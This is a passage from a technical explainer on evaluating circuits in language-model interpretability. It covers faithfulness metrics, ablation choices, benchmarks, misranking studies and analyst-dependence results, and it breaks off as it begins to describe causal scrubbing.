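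*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also takes a pragmatic view, but adds that anyone who believes a network has one true algorithm still needs evidence that singles it out. When several explanations survive testing, it recommends reporting all of them instead of an arbitrary one. Such a report can still be informative, because it can state what the explanations share, and a shared claim is at least as probable as any one of them. For the XOR network, the report could state that Q detects when both inputs are 1 and leave open which of two other neurons performs the remaining step. In the *Lion King* example, every four-neuron subset that Yavuz checked in Qwen3-1.7B produced "Simba" and contained the same two neurons.

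## What does a circuit's faithfulness score measure?

In the XOR networks, the number of explanations that passed depended on which tests were used. For circuits in language models, the best-known test is the faithfulness score. Researchers calculate it in several ways, so two groups can get very different scores for the same circuit on the same sentences.

### From prompts to a score

Researchers use clean prompts, such as the IOI sentence about John and Mary, and corrupted prompts, which have the same form but lack the information the task depends on. For the IOI task, a corrupted prompt contains three different names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", so there is no right answer. During a run on a clean prompt, the researchers ablate everything outside the circuit by substituting values from corrupted prompts, then compare the output with the intact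 model's.

One common comparison uses the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one:

logit difference recovered = 100% × (circuit's logit difference) / (full model's logit difference).

A logit difference is the natural logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 for GPT-2 small, which corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as probable as "John". Their circuit's average was 0.46 lower, at 3.10, which is 87% of the model's and corresponds to a ratio of about 22.

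This formula can give a circuit credit for a preference that would exist without it. Many recent papers, including *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), therefore subtract what remains when everything is ablated:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is the chosen measure, M the full model, C the circuit and ∅ the "empty circuit", with every component ablated. If the logit differences are 4 for the model, 3 for the circuit and 2 for the empty circuit, the first formula gives 75% and the second only 0.5.

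Both formulas ignore every token except the two names. An alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens:

KL(model ‖ circuit) = Σ p(t) × ln(p(t) / q(t)),

where p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to token t. It is zero if the two agree completely and has no upper limit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures faithfulness this way at the last position of the prompt. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.5 and "John" 0.05, while the circuit gives them 0.1 and 0.01. "Mary" is ten times as probable as "John" in both cases, so the circuit recovers 100% of the logit difference. But the circuit has moved most of its probability to other words, and the KL divergence is about 0.58 if it raised them all in proportion. Which measure is better depends on whether the explanation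 is meant to cover the choice between two names or the whole prediction.

### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues did not think faithfulness was enough. They imagined a model with two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, which gives the right answer if either works. C₁ alone would be perfectly faithful, but an explanation that mentioned only C₁ would leave out half of what the model does.

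They therefore added a criterion of completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to remain similar when both suffer the same damage. Let F be the average logit difference and K any set of components in the circuit. For every K, the incompleteness score

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. In the imagined model, removing all of C₁ leaves the proposed circuit with nothing, while the full model still works because of C₂. The score is then large, and the omission comes to light.

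A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only some of them. The incompleteness scores were small when they chose the subset K at random or removed one of the seven groups of heads. But when they built K one component at a time to make the score as large as possible, it reached 3.09, close to the model's entire logit difference. Most of the sets built this way mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious meaning, and Wang and colleagues did not explain them.

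Their third criterion, minimality, guards against padding. For every component v in the circuit, there should be some set K such that removing v matters once K is gone:

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| should be large.

The set K accounts for redundancy. In the imagined model, removing part of C₁ has no effect while C₂ is working, so C₁'s contribution is visible only after C₂ is removed. Every component of the IOI circuit met the test's low threshold, changing the logit difference by at least 1% of the model's total.

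The smaller circuit left out the Backup and Negative Name Movers, but its average was still within 0.1 of the model's. The extra criteria were more informative about this circuit than faithfulness was. Random and group knockouts showed that it was incomplete, although the adversarial search found similarly large failures in the larger circuit too.

Later papers often use "completeness" for a simpler test. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a circuit is complete if ablating it alone does as much damage as ablating the whole model. This test would count against C₁, because C₂ would keep the model working with C₁ ablated, but it involves only one knockout rather than a search through many.

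### What different ablations remove

The choice of replacement value determines what the rest of the network can still contribute.

| Ablation | What it removes | What the IOI circuit must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything the component outputs | Work out that a name should come next, and which one |
| Mean | Whatever varies among the reference prompts | Choose the right name, given that the sentence calls for one |
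| Resampling | The same, but it puts information from another prompt in its place | Choose the right name while the rest of the network carries information about other names |

Zero ablation removes a component's output by setting it to zero, which is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on the average output as a constant, so zeroing it can disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. In experiments on adapting models to new languages, *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) also reports more variable scores with zero ablation, and warns that a high score may come from removing heads that had been interfering.

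Wang and colleagues instead used averages over the three-name prompts. Every ordinary IOI sentence repeats a name, so averages over those sentences would have preserved the information that a name was repeated. Components outside the circuit could then have helped it detect the repetition.

The difference between averaging and resampling is clearest in another task Miller and colleagues examined, in which a model recalls which of three sports a famous player plays. When they replaced all the model's activations with averages, it was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. When they resampled from a prompt about a player of a different sport, it was never right, because those activations pointed to a wrong answer. The published circuit also scored 0% under resampling. This doesn't refute the original work, which aimed only to locate where the model recalls the fact, but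 it shows how much harder a test can become when the replacement activations favor a competing answer.

### Six choices and one circuit

Miller and colleagues list six choices that researchers make when they test a circuit:

- how finely to divide the network, for example into heads or single neurons
- whether to ablate components, the connections between them or whole paths from input to output
- which replacement value to use
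- whether to ablate at every token position or only where the circuit says a component is inactive
- whether to damage a run on a clean prompt or repair a run on a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

The last two choices together give four tests. In one, researchers damage everything outside the circuit and see whether the behaviour survives. In another, they start from a corrupted prompt and see whether restoring the circuit's clean activations brings the behaviour back. These two tests are not equivalent, because in the second the restored signal can also travel along connections that the circuit leaves out. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

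They then tested the IOI circuit in several ways. The published 87% came from replacing components with averages, at the positions the circuit specifies. Ablating connections instead of components gave much higher scores. Resampling gave lower scores than averaging, though for connections the difference was not statistically significant. Ignoring token positions also lowered the scores. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%. A score above 100% means the ablated parts had been pushing the model away from the right name, and a negative score means the circuit ranks the wrong name higher.

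Some of the choices that affect the score are not arbitrary, because they follow from the hypothesis. If researchers describe a circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, as Wang and colleagues did, they should ablate connections at those positions. That test is the closest to the hypothesis, but for the IOI circuit it gave a median well over 100%, one of the results that made the hypothesis look least accurate. Other choices change the question, so the score should be expected to change too. The most worrying differences come from details that nobody would think of as part of the hypothesis. The score rose steadily with the number of three-name prompts used to calculate the averages, and it was higher when the names came in the order BABA than ABBA.

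More recent measurements show the same sensitivity. Zhang and colleagues' score of 0.956 for the published circuit came from averages. The score fell to 0.644 with resampling and to 0.906 with "optimal ablation", which uses constants learned to keep the output as close as possible to the full model's. Resampling gave the lowest score, but the circuit reproduced far more of the model's errors with it (40.6%) than with averaging. It agreed with only 91.2% of the model's correct answers under resampling.

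### How an average can hide the misses

A faithfulness score also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose there are only two prompts:

| | First prompt | Second prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model's logit difference | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Circuit's logit difference | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Percentage recovered | 50% | 200% | 125% |

Dividing the average differences gives 2/2.5, or 80%, while averaging the two percentages gives 125%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages gave substantially higher figures for the IOI circuit.

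Dividing the averages gives more weight to prompts on which the model's logit difference is large. Averaging the percentages weights all prompts equally, but a prompt's percentage can be extreme when the model's logit difference is close to zero. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the circuit scores 20,000%, and a single prompt like this can dominate the average. Near-zero differences are probably why Miller and colleagues found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

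Both methods also let errors cancel. The circuit in the table is wrong by 2 on one prompt and by 1 on the other, but one method gives 80%, a modest shortfall, and the other gives 125%, a modest excess. Real circuits have this problem too. Miller and colleagues found that even among the middle half of IOI prompts, scores varied by as much as 50 percentage points. They recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average. Averaging the absolute errors, which gives 1.5 for the circuit in the table, would also reveal the misses.

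### When the true circuit depends on the ablation

Miller and colleagues tested whether these variations are only measurement error around a single true circuit. They used Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into a transformer's parameters without training, so the model's algorithm is known exactly.

One of the compiled models calculates, at each position, the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". Given y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4. An attention head in the second layer receives a connection directly from the input, and the model uses only the position of each token from this connection.

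Whether this connection belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation. The third token is in third place in every input, so resampling from another input leaves the positional information intact. The model still works, and the connection appears unnecessary. Zero ablation erases the positional information, and the connection becomes essential. Both results are correct. We already know the full program, so learning more about the model couldn't settle which circuit is the true one. The open question is whether keeping track of position counts as part of the task.

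The choice of ablation method had already caused a misunderstanding. Arthur Conmy and colleagues had tested three automatic methods for finding circuits on compiled models, and none had fully recovered the known answer. But that answer was based on zero ablation, while the search methods used resampling or approximated it. When Miller and colleagues changed the answer to match, and adapted two of the methods to search for connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly. They conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". A circuit diagram without its ablation method is therefore an incomplete claim, even if every component in it is correct.

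### A different set of prompts

The clean prompts also define the task. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed prompts from two unrelated tasks, addition and entity binding, in equal parts. In entity binding, a model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the contents of one box. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for addition scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the circuit for entity binding scored 0.12 on addition, which suggests that the model handles the two tasks differently. A single circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, and nearly all its connections appeared in one or both of the separate circuits. A circuit with a high score may therefore combine two mechanisms, which someone who saw only the score might describe as one.

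A circuit can also be faithful on one version of a task but not on another. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks, for example by changing active sentences to passive ones, and checked whether a circuit found on one variant remained faithful on another. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 showed transfer in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A score for "the IOI task" or "entity binding" is therefore a score for a particular set of sentences. These figures don't show that most variants have separate mechanisms, because one-way transfer may only mean that one variant needs everything the other needs and something more.

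### Testing circuits statistically

A faithfulness score of 87% is hard to judge without a standard for how good a circuit should be. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) proposes three strict tests to provide one. Each starts from the assumption that the circuit is ideal and checks for evidence against that assumption.

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit does better than the full model on a prompt. If they are equivalent, each should do better about half the time, and Shi and colleagues allowed anything between 40% and 60%. The independence test knocks out the circuit and checks whether the remainder's performance still varies with the full model's across prompts. If it does, the remainder must still contain information relevant to the task. The minimality test adds random, presumably useless paths to the circuit, then compares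 the effect of removing each of the circuit's own connections with that of removing an added one.

They applied the tests to two compiled Tracr models and four circuits that researchers had found in trained models:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled Tracr models | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
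| Docstring (naming the next argument in a description of computer code) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than (completing "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed every test, IOI and Greater-Than, come from GPT-2 small. The induction and docstring circuits come from much smaller transformers. About 20% of the IOI circuit's connections, and about half of the Greater-Than circuit's, could be removed with little effect on faithfulness.

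The failure on minimality is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that every component contributed, because the tests were different. Wang and colleagues tested heads, and could first knock out whatever set of other components best revealed a head's contribution. Shi and colleagues tested single connections with the rest of the circuit in place, so a redundant connection will look useless.

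The tests also have weaknesses. The equivalence test ignores the size of each win and treats an even split of wins and losses as perfect, so the circuit in the two-prompt example would get a perfect result despite being wrong both times. Passing a test means only that there was no significant evidence against the circuit, and passing is easier with little data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests would miss a real flaw.

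Two other tests, both more lenient, compare a circuit with random ones. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, which is good evidence that the two circuits are not arbitrary. Random circuits of the same size are much easier to beat. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, all 75 circuits beat every one of 100 random sets of equal size.

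In the other lenient test, knocking out any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than knocking out random connections outside it. But for IOI and Greater-Than, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone. This happened when the replacement activations came from corrupted prompts, but not when they were zeros. Shi and colleagues concluded that the effect of a knockout is not enough to judge a circuit.

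### Common standards since 2025

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) responded to this variety by fixing many of the choices in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. MIB has four tasks and four main language models, and pairs each clean prompt with a fixed corrupted one so that everyone removes the same information. It keeps one set of test prompts private. It scores methods instead of single circuits, using circuits from each method at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them.

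Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some wanted the parts that help a model do a task, while others wanted every part that affects its behaviour, including parts that make it worse. MIB has a measure for each. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a fraction k of the connections, then

- circuit performance ratio (CPR) = ∫ f(k) dk, where higher is better
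- circuit–model distance (CMD) = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, where 0 is best.

If a method's circuits scored 0.5 over half the range of sizes and 1.5 over the other half, its CPR would be 1, the same as a perfect match, but its CMD would be 0.5. Circuits that outdo the model also raise CPR. In a 2025 competition based on MIB, one standard method had a CPR of 3.20 for the IOI task in Gemma-2 (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). That may be useful for improving the model's performance, but a circuit three times as decisive as the model is not a faithful account of it. CMD is the better measure for explanations, although errors can still cancel if researchers average over prompts before they calculate f.

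Using the same corrupted prompts throughout makes scores comparable, but it doesn't show that they are the right prompts. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of prompts largely defines the task. This choice also favours methods that make the same one. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, one search method had a CMD of 0.03 when it used MIB's kind of resampling to find circuits and 0.29 when it used averages, while random circuits scored 0.75. Mueller and colleagues had expected resampling to do better because it made the search resemble the test, much as it did when Miller and colleagues matched the answer key to the search methods. A benchmark also assumes that better circuits get better scores, and *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) examines cases in which they do not.

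*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) criticizes how MIB weights circuit sizes. Half of the range covers circuits with more than 50% of the network, where almost any method does well, while the small circuits that people can hope to understand count for very little. The paper proposes a score that spaces the sizes logarithmically and gives no credit for faithfulness above 1. In one comparison of two methods, the first method's circuits worked from the smallest sizes up, while the second's recovered nothing until they contained about 1% of the heads, and then their faithfulness rose above 1. The second method did better on CPR (1.01 to 0.94) and very slightly better on CMD, but the first did better on the new score (0.76 to 0.59).

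They also remove the circuit and measure the damage to the task. Their "kill" score is this damage as a fraction of the damage from ablating all the candidate components. A high score could mean only that the circuit contains parts the model needs for everything, so a second score, "net", subtracts the average damage to other tasks. In Qwen3-1.7B, one common method matched the best "kill" score on four of five tasks, but its "net" score was negative on three. Removing those three circuits hurt other tasks more, on average, than the task each was supposed to explain.

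## Do faithfulness scores pick out the better circuit?

MIB assumes that better circuits get higher scores, and so do researchers who use a score to decide which connections a circuit should keep. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Chuqin Geng and colleagues tested this assumption on pairs of circuits of equal size, so that neither could score higher just by containing more of the model.

### Choosing between two circuits

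They measured each circuit in two ways. The faithfulness score, F, was the KL divergence between the outputs of the model and the circuit, averaged over 100 prompts and with its sign reversed so that higher is better. The second measure, Q, was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model on 100 new prompts, including when the model was wrong. (For the Greater-Than task, Q was how often the circuit gave a valid year.) The score misranks two circuits, B and W, if

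Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B).

W agrees with the model less often but gets the higher score. Geng and colleagues always used resampling to calculate Q, but for F they tried resampling, averages and zeros.

In their first experiment, they made many circuits of the same size by swapping some components of known circuits for others from outside, without using a search method. With resampling, the score misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs on four language-model tasks (IOI, Greater-Than, docstring and completing acronyms). With zeros, it misranked 53.4% of the Greater-Than pairs, slightly worse than chance. In those misranked pairs, the circuit with the higher score had a Q about 26 percentage points lower on average.

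They then compared circuits from four automatic search methods on the same four tasks. EAP and EAP-IG use gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, ACDC removes connections one at a time and measures the effect, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. The table gives the share of misranked pairs and, in brackets, the average loss of Q in those pairs in percentage points.

| Search method | F with resampling | F with averages | F with zeros |
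|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Changing the formula made little difference. Over all four methods, with resampling, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of pairs and logit difference 16.4%.

The losses with resampling are small. One percentage point of Q is a single prompt out of 100, so another set of prompts might have reversed many of these misrankings. But in the first experiment, 333 of the 2,879 misrankings on language-model tasks with resampling involved a loss of at least five points.

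The circuit with the lower Q also may not always be the worse one. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.51 and "John" 0.49. One circuit gives them 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The first circuit has a KL divergence of only 0.0008 but gives the wrong name. The second has a KL divergence of 0.49 but gives the same answer as the model. This counts against the score if the aim is to reproduce answers, but the first circuit is arguably the better description of a model that gives the two names nearly equal probabilities.

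Q also uses resampling, so it isn't a neutral test. A high Q means the circuit gives the model's answers under one particular kind of ablation. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit could do this without recovering the model's mechanism. Their results therefore show that the faithfulness score can fail to predict behaviour, but not that it picks the wrong mechanism.

### Models with a known mechanism

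To test whether faithfulness scores pick out the correct circuit, researchers need models whose mechanism they already know. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 such small transformers. Its training method makes chosen components carry out a specified algorithm and keeps the other components from affecting the output. Earlier evaluations of search methods relied mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, such as the IOI circuit, which can't be checked against a known mechanism.

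Geng and colleagues used ten of these models and compared each true circuit with altered versions of the same size. With resampling, the score misranked at most 9.3% of comparisons on any task, and the average loss in Q was always below half a point. The score was far less reliable with zeros. On one task it misranked 71.7% of comparisons, and the circuits that wrongly scored higher lost 61 points of Q on average.

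These results are strong evidence against relying on zero ablation and only weak evidence against resampling. They may make resampling look better than it is, because the *InterpBench* models are simpler than ordinary language models. With resampling, the score misranked 8.7% of pairs of circuits from the search methods in the *InterpBench* models, about half the rate on the language-model tasks.

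### Context distortion

The components in a circuit receive inputs from the rest of the model. Ablating the rest changes those inputs, so the components may compute something they normally wouldn't. Geng and colleagues call this context distortion. It can affect two circuits differently, so a circuit may score well because it is less sensitive to the changed inputs rather than because it resembles the model. Resampling, which replaces activations with ones from another input, doesn't avoid the problem, because an activation that is normal in a sentence about Daniel and a drink may be out of place in one about Mary and some flowers.

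To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the error had appeared on two separate sets of prompts and Q differed by at least half a point. For each pair, they restored the signals that some connections outside the circuits carry in the intact model, and left everything else ablated. They tried up to 50 choices of connections per pair, looking for ones that corrected the ranking, and checked those on new prompts. A correction held up for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that resampling had misranked.

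The small restorations are the most informative. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the outside signals, typically the inputs to a single component, was enough to change which circuit scored higher. A change after restoring 80% is not surprising, because restoring every signal would turn both circuits back into the full model. The 60 cases are good evidence that context distortion contributed to these misrankings. They don't show how often it causes misranking in general, because Geng and colleagues selected the cases and tried many restorations on each.

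The method can't serve as a better score either, because a restored signal may contain information about the answer that the circuit could not have computed. Geng and colleagues leave open how to isolate a circuit without distorting its inputs.

### The model's mistakes

GPT-2 small gets fewer than 1% of IOI sentences wrong, so 100 test prompts contain about one mistake. A circuit could therefore have a Q of 99% without reproducing any of the model's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Geng's, avoided this problem by counting the mistakes separately.

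The published IOI circuit and circuits from three automatic methods all miss most of the model's errors. When Zhang and colleagues replaced everything outside each circuit with averages, the circuits matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. Random guessing would match half the errors, since there are only two possible answers. The circuits did worse because they usually gave the right name when the model did not. The automatic methods' objective doesn't explain the gap, because all three optimized for matching the model's whole output distribution, not the right answers.

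A shortage of mistakes in the search data does not seem to fully explain why the circuits reproduce errors less well than correct answers. Gemma-2 was wrong on 38% of the science questions that Zhang and colleagues used to find a circuit in it, yet a circuit with 1% of the connections matched 80.3% of the model's correct answers on new questions and only 54.4% of its errors. When they gave errors half of the total weight in another search on the IOI task, the share of errors reproduced rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

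Another possible explanation is that models tend to make mistakes when two answers are nearly tied, and a small discrepancy can then tip the circuit the other way. To check this, Zhang and colleagues compared the errors with correct answers that were equally close. This removed the gap for one circuit in Llama-3.1, which matched 54.9% of the errors and 46.7% of the equally close correct answers. For IOI, the gap remained with every circuit and kind of ablation they tested. A circuit's failure to reproduce errors therefore doesn't always mean that it lacks part of the mechanism.

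Zhang and colleagues found missing parts in the published IOI circuit. When they restored the omitted heads, the signal from the S-Inhibition Heads changed. Feeding this changed signal alone to the original circuit's Name Movers reproduced 120 of the 137 errors that the enlarged circuit had recovered. The original circuit already contained heads that could make the model's mistakes, but those heads were not receiving the input that led to the mistakes. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting agreement on correct and incorrect answers separately, and they regard reproducing errors as a necessary but not sufficient test of an explanation.

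### Searching for the worst prompts

A circuit can also fail badly on a few prompts that the model gets right. To find such failures, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, paired 1,000 ordinary prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones and measured the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's outputs for all million pairs. The IOI circuit had an average divergence of 5.15 and a maximum of 14.64. For scale, the divergence is about 7 when the model gives a name a probability of 1 and the circuit gives it 0.001.

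This was a harsh test, because the corrupted sentences could differ in the place and the object as well as the names. In a second version, only the names differed, as in the original IOI tests. The average fell to 0.59, but the maximum was still 8.83. In one sentence, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives someone a necklace. The model answered "Stephen", but the circuit confidently answered "Jacob".

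The Greater-Than circuit did much better. In the second version, its divergence never exceeded 0.60, and its leading answers were valid years even in the ten worst cases. So testing a small part of a model does not inevitably produce failures like the IOI circuit's.

The IOI circuit did especially badly when the object in the sentence was a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggested that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The evidence for this explanation is weak, since there were only eight objects and basketballs were also among the worst cases. But Zhang and colleagues found that heads omitted from the circuit carry information about the object, which supports the broader suspicion that the object matters.

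They also calculated that 1,049 randomly sampled prompts are enough for such a test to give, with 95% confidence, an upper limit on the divergence for 99% of prompts. Sampling can't provide a similar limit for the worst prompt, which would matter if someone were deliberately looking for inputs on which an explanation fails.

### How much depends on the analyst

Mahale's IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, which shared so few connections, came from a study of how much an explanation depends on the analyst's choices. The study combined options for seven choices, including the search objective, the kind of ablation, the score and the sample of prompts. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the required score. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers contributed most and how widely the computation was spread.

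The statements were modelled on documents that the EU AI Act requires. Providers of high-risk AI systems must describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", and people affected by certain automated decisions have a right to a meaningful explanation. The Act does not ask for circuits, but Mahale considers them an obvious source of evidence for such documents. An audit is worth having only if two competent auditors would reach the same conclusion, so Mahale measured how often two combinations gave different statements:

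flip rate = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1)),

where N is the number of combinations that produced a statement and n is the number that produced each particular one.

The flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, with 41.1% of the total, credited the early layers and many components. The next, with 28.5%, credited the late layers and few components. Mahale proposes that companies should file a statement only if a large majority of defensible analyses support it. In all six versions of the statements, none reached even the most lenient threshold, 80%. The simplest version allowed only two statements, and the more common one reached 72.9%.

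Mahale says that the two most common statements contradict each other, but the conflict is partly due to circuit size. The accepted explanation of the IOI task needs both early and late heads, and a circuit of ten connections has little room for both. All the circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections led to the same statement. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the flip rate fell to 27.5%, compared with 42.3% for random circuits. The search methods had therefore found something real about the model, although more than a quarter of same-sized pairs still led to different statements.

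No single rule would have made the analyses agree. Using the same score throughout helped most, but the flip rate was still 59.4%. The 73.2% figure also depends on which combinations produced an acceptable circuit. One kind of score nearly always produced one, while another failed 78% of the time, so the first had far more influence on the result. The study covers only one model and one task. Mahale had planned a repeat on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper appeared.

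### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Two analysts who report different connections may still have found the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in which a model reads a series of words, sees the first five again and must predict the word that followed them. They searched for circuits using words from each of four frequency bands, from rare to common, and using a mixture. They ran three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

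Most of the apparent difference between the models' circuits for rare and common words came from the search itself. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different frequency bands shared 37% of their connections on average, and circuits from repeated searches within one band shared only 39%.

They then tested whether the differences affected what the circuits did by adding the connections unique to each band to a core shared by all the circuits. These connections improved performance on other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own. If the connections found only with rare words were specialized for them, they should have helped mainly with rare words. The researchers also swapped activations between prompts from different bands, and in the four larger models the output changed as expected at least 94% of the time. They call the apparent differences "phantom specialization". As a check, they trained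 small transformers to use two different rules depending on a cue, and the same tests detected that difference.

The circuits were only partly interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, those found with rarer words gave the correct answer on 92.1% of prompts with more common words, but those found with more common words did so on only 71.7% of prompts with rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits.

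The conflicting statements would be less worrying if Mahale's circuits were also versions of one mechanism, but Mahale argues that they did not behave alike. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, hardly more than chance would produce given their overall accuracy. This supports the argument for the collection as a whole, but a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and circuits of that size were right about half the time. These small circuits may be poor ones rather than evidence of rival mechanisms. The two studies are compatible, because Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the words but not the method, whereas Mahale varied the method.

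Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a common way of testing circuits can hide missing connections. When a circuit includes one connection from a component, many evaluations leave all of that component's outgoing connections intact. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised the shared core's accuracy by 85 percentage points, because most of the working connections were outside the core.

Measures of overlap can be misleading too. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, studied transformers that predict the next step of a short logical proof. They compared an ordinary model with one trained with 75% of its weights held at zero. The two models' ten most important attention heads had an overlap score of 0.67, or about eight heads in common. But many heads had tied scores, and the program broke ties by taking heads in numerical order, which favoured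 the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap score fell to 0.03, or less than one head in common.

Some of Sheng and Fu's other conclusions were more robust. Circuits for proofs that combined several rules contained components absent from the circuits for the separate rules. In the sparse model, ablating these components reduced accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single-rule proofs stayed above 99%. This result supports a claim about what the components do, which overlap alone could not. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers state how they broke ties and what overlap they would expect by chance.

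### Keeping only the stable parts

If searches keep producing different circuits, one remedy is to repeat the search and keep the parts that recur. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a method with a mathematical guarantee. The method deletes random examples from the dataset, runs the search on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps only the components or connections that nearly all runs select.

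With 99.9% confidence, the parts the method includes would stay the same if someone added, removed or replaced up to r examples in the original dataset, where

r = ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p, rounded down.

Here p is the probability of deleting each example and τ is the share of votes required. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is 1. Larger datasets allow more deletion, and Anani and colleagues obtained guarantees for up to 59 changes.

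The resulting circuits were also smaller. For the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit had 58% fewer connections than the ordinary one, and both were right on every test prompt. On a harder version of the task with unfamiliar prompts, the certified circuit was 91% accurate, compared with 85% for the ordinary one. This suggests that many of the discarded connections reflected quirks of the dataset.

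The method guarantees that a circuit is stable, not that it is correct, so it will certify any mistake that the search makes on every sample. It also protects only against disagreement caused by the choice of examples. In Mahale's study, using a fixed sample of prompts lowered the flip rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, while the choice of score had a much larger effect. Anani and colleagues warn against treating a certified circuit as a complete account of a model.

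The accuracy figures for certified circuits also call for caution. On a set of difficult photographs, circuits in an image classifier were right 94% of the time, while the full network was right only 7% of the time. But the researchers tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score perfectly. And a circuit that recognises objects the network gets wrong does not explain the network's errors.

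## What does causal scrubbing test, and what does it miss?

Researchers calculate a circuit's faithfulness score without using the roles they have assigned to its components. In 2022, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published *Causal Scrubbing*, which describes a test that can also use these roles. If a component only detects repeated names, its activation on one sentence with a repeated name should work equally well in any other such sentence. Causal scrubbing makes all the swaps of this kind that a hypothesis permits, many of them in a single run, and measures how much the model's performance drops.

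### Writing an explanation as a hypothesis

Researchers first choose a behaviour and express it as an average over a dataset. Usually this is the model's average loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. A hypothesis about the behaviour has three parts:

- a graph of the model's computation, which researchers may rewrite in any way that preserves its output on the dataset, for instance by splitting a head's output into a sum of terms
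- an interpretation graph, whose nodes compute simple features such as "the first number is greater than 3"
- a correspondence, which pairs each node of the interpretation with a different node of the model. Wherever the interpretation has a connection, the model must have one too.

Any part of the model without a partner in the interpretation is unimportant, according to the hypothesis.

Causal scrubbing tests only whether inputs with the same value in the interpretation are interchangeable in the model. The correspondence between interpretation and model doesn't specify which activation stands for which value. The labels "this name is a repeat" and "this name is new" would permit the same swaps, because they divide the inputs into the same two groups.

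### The algorithm on a small example

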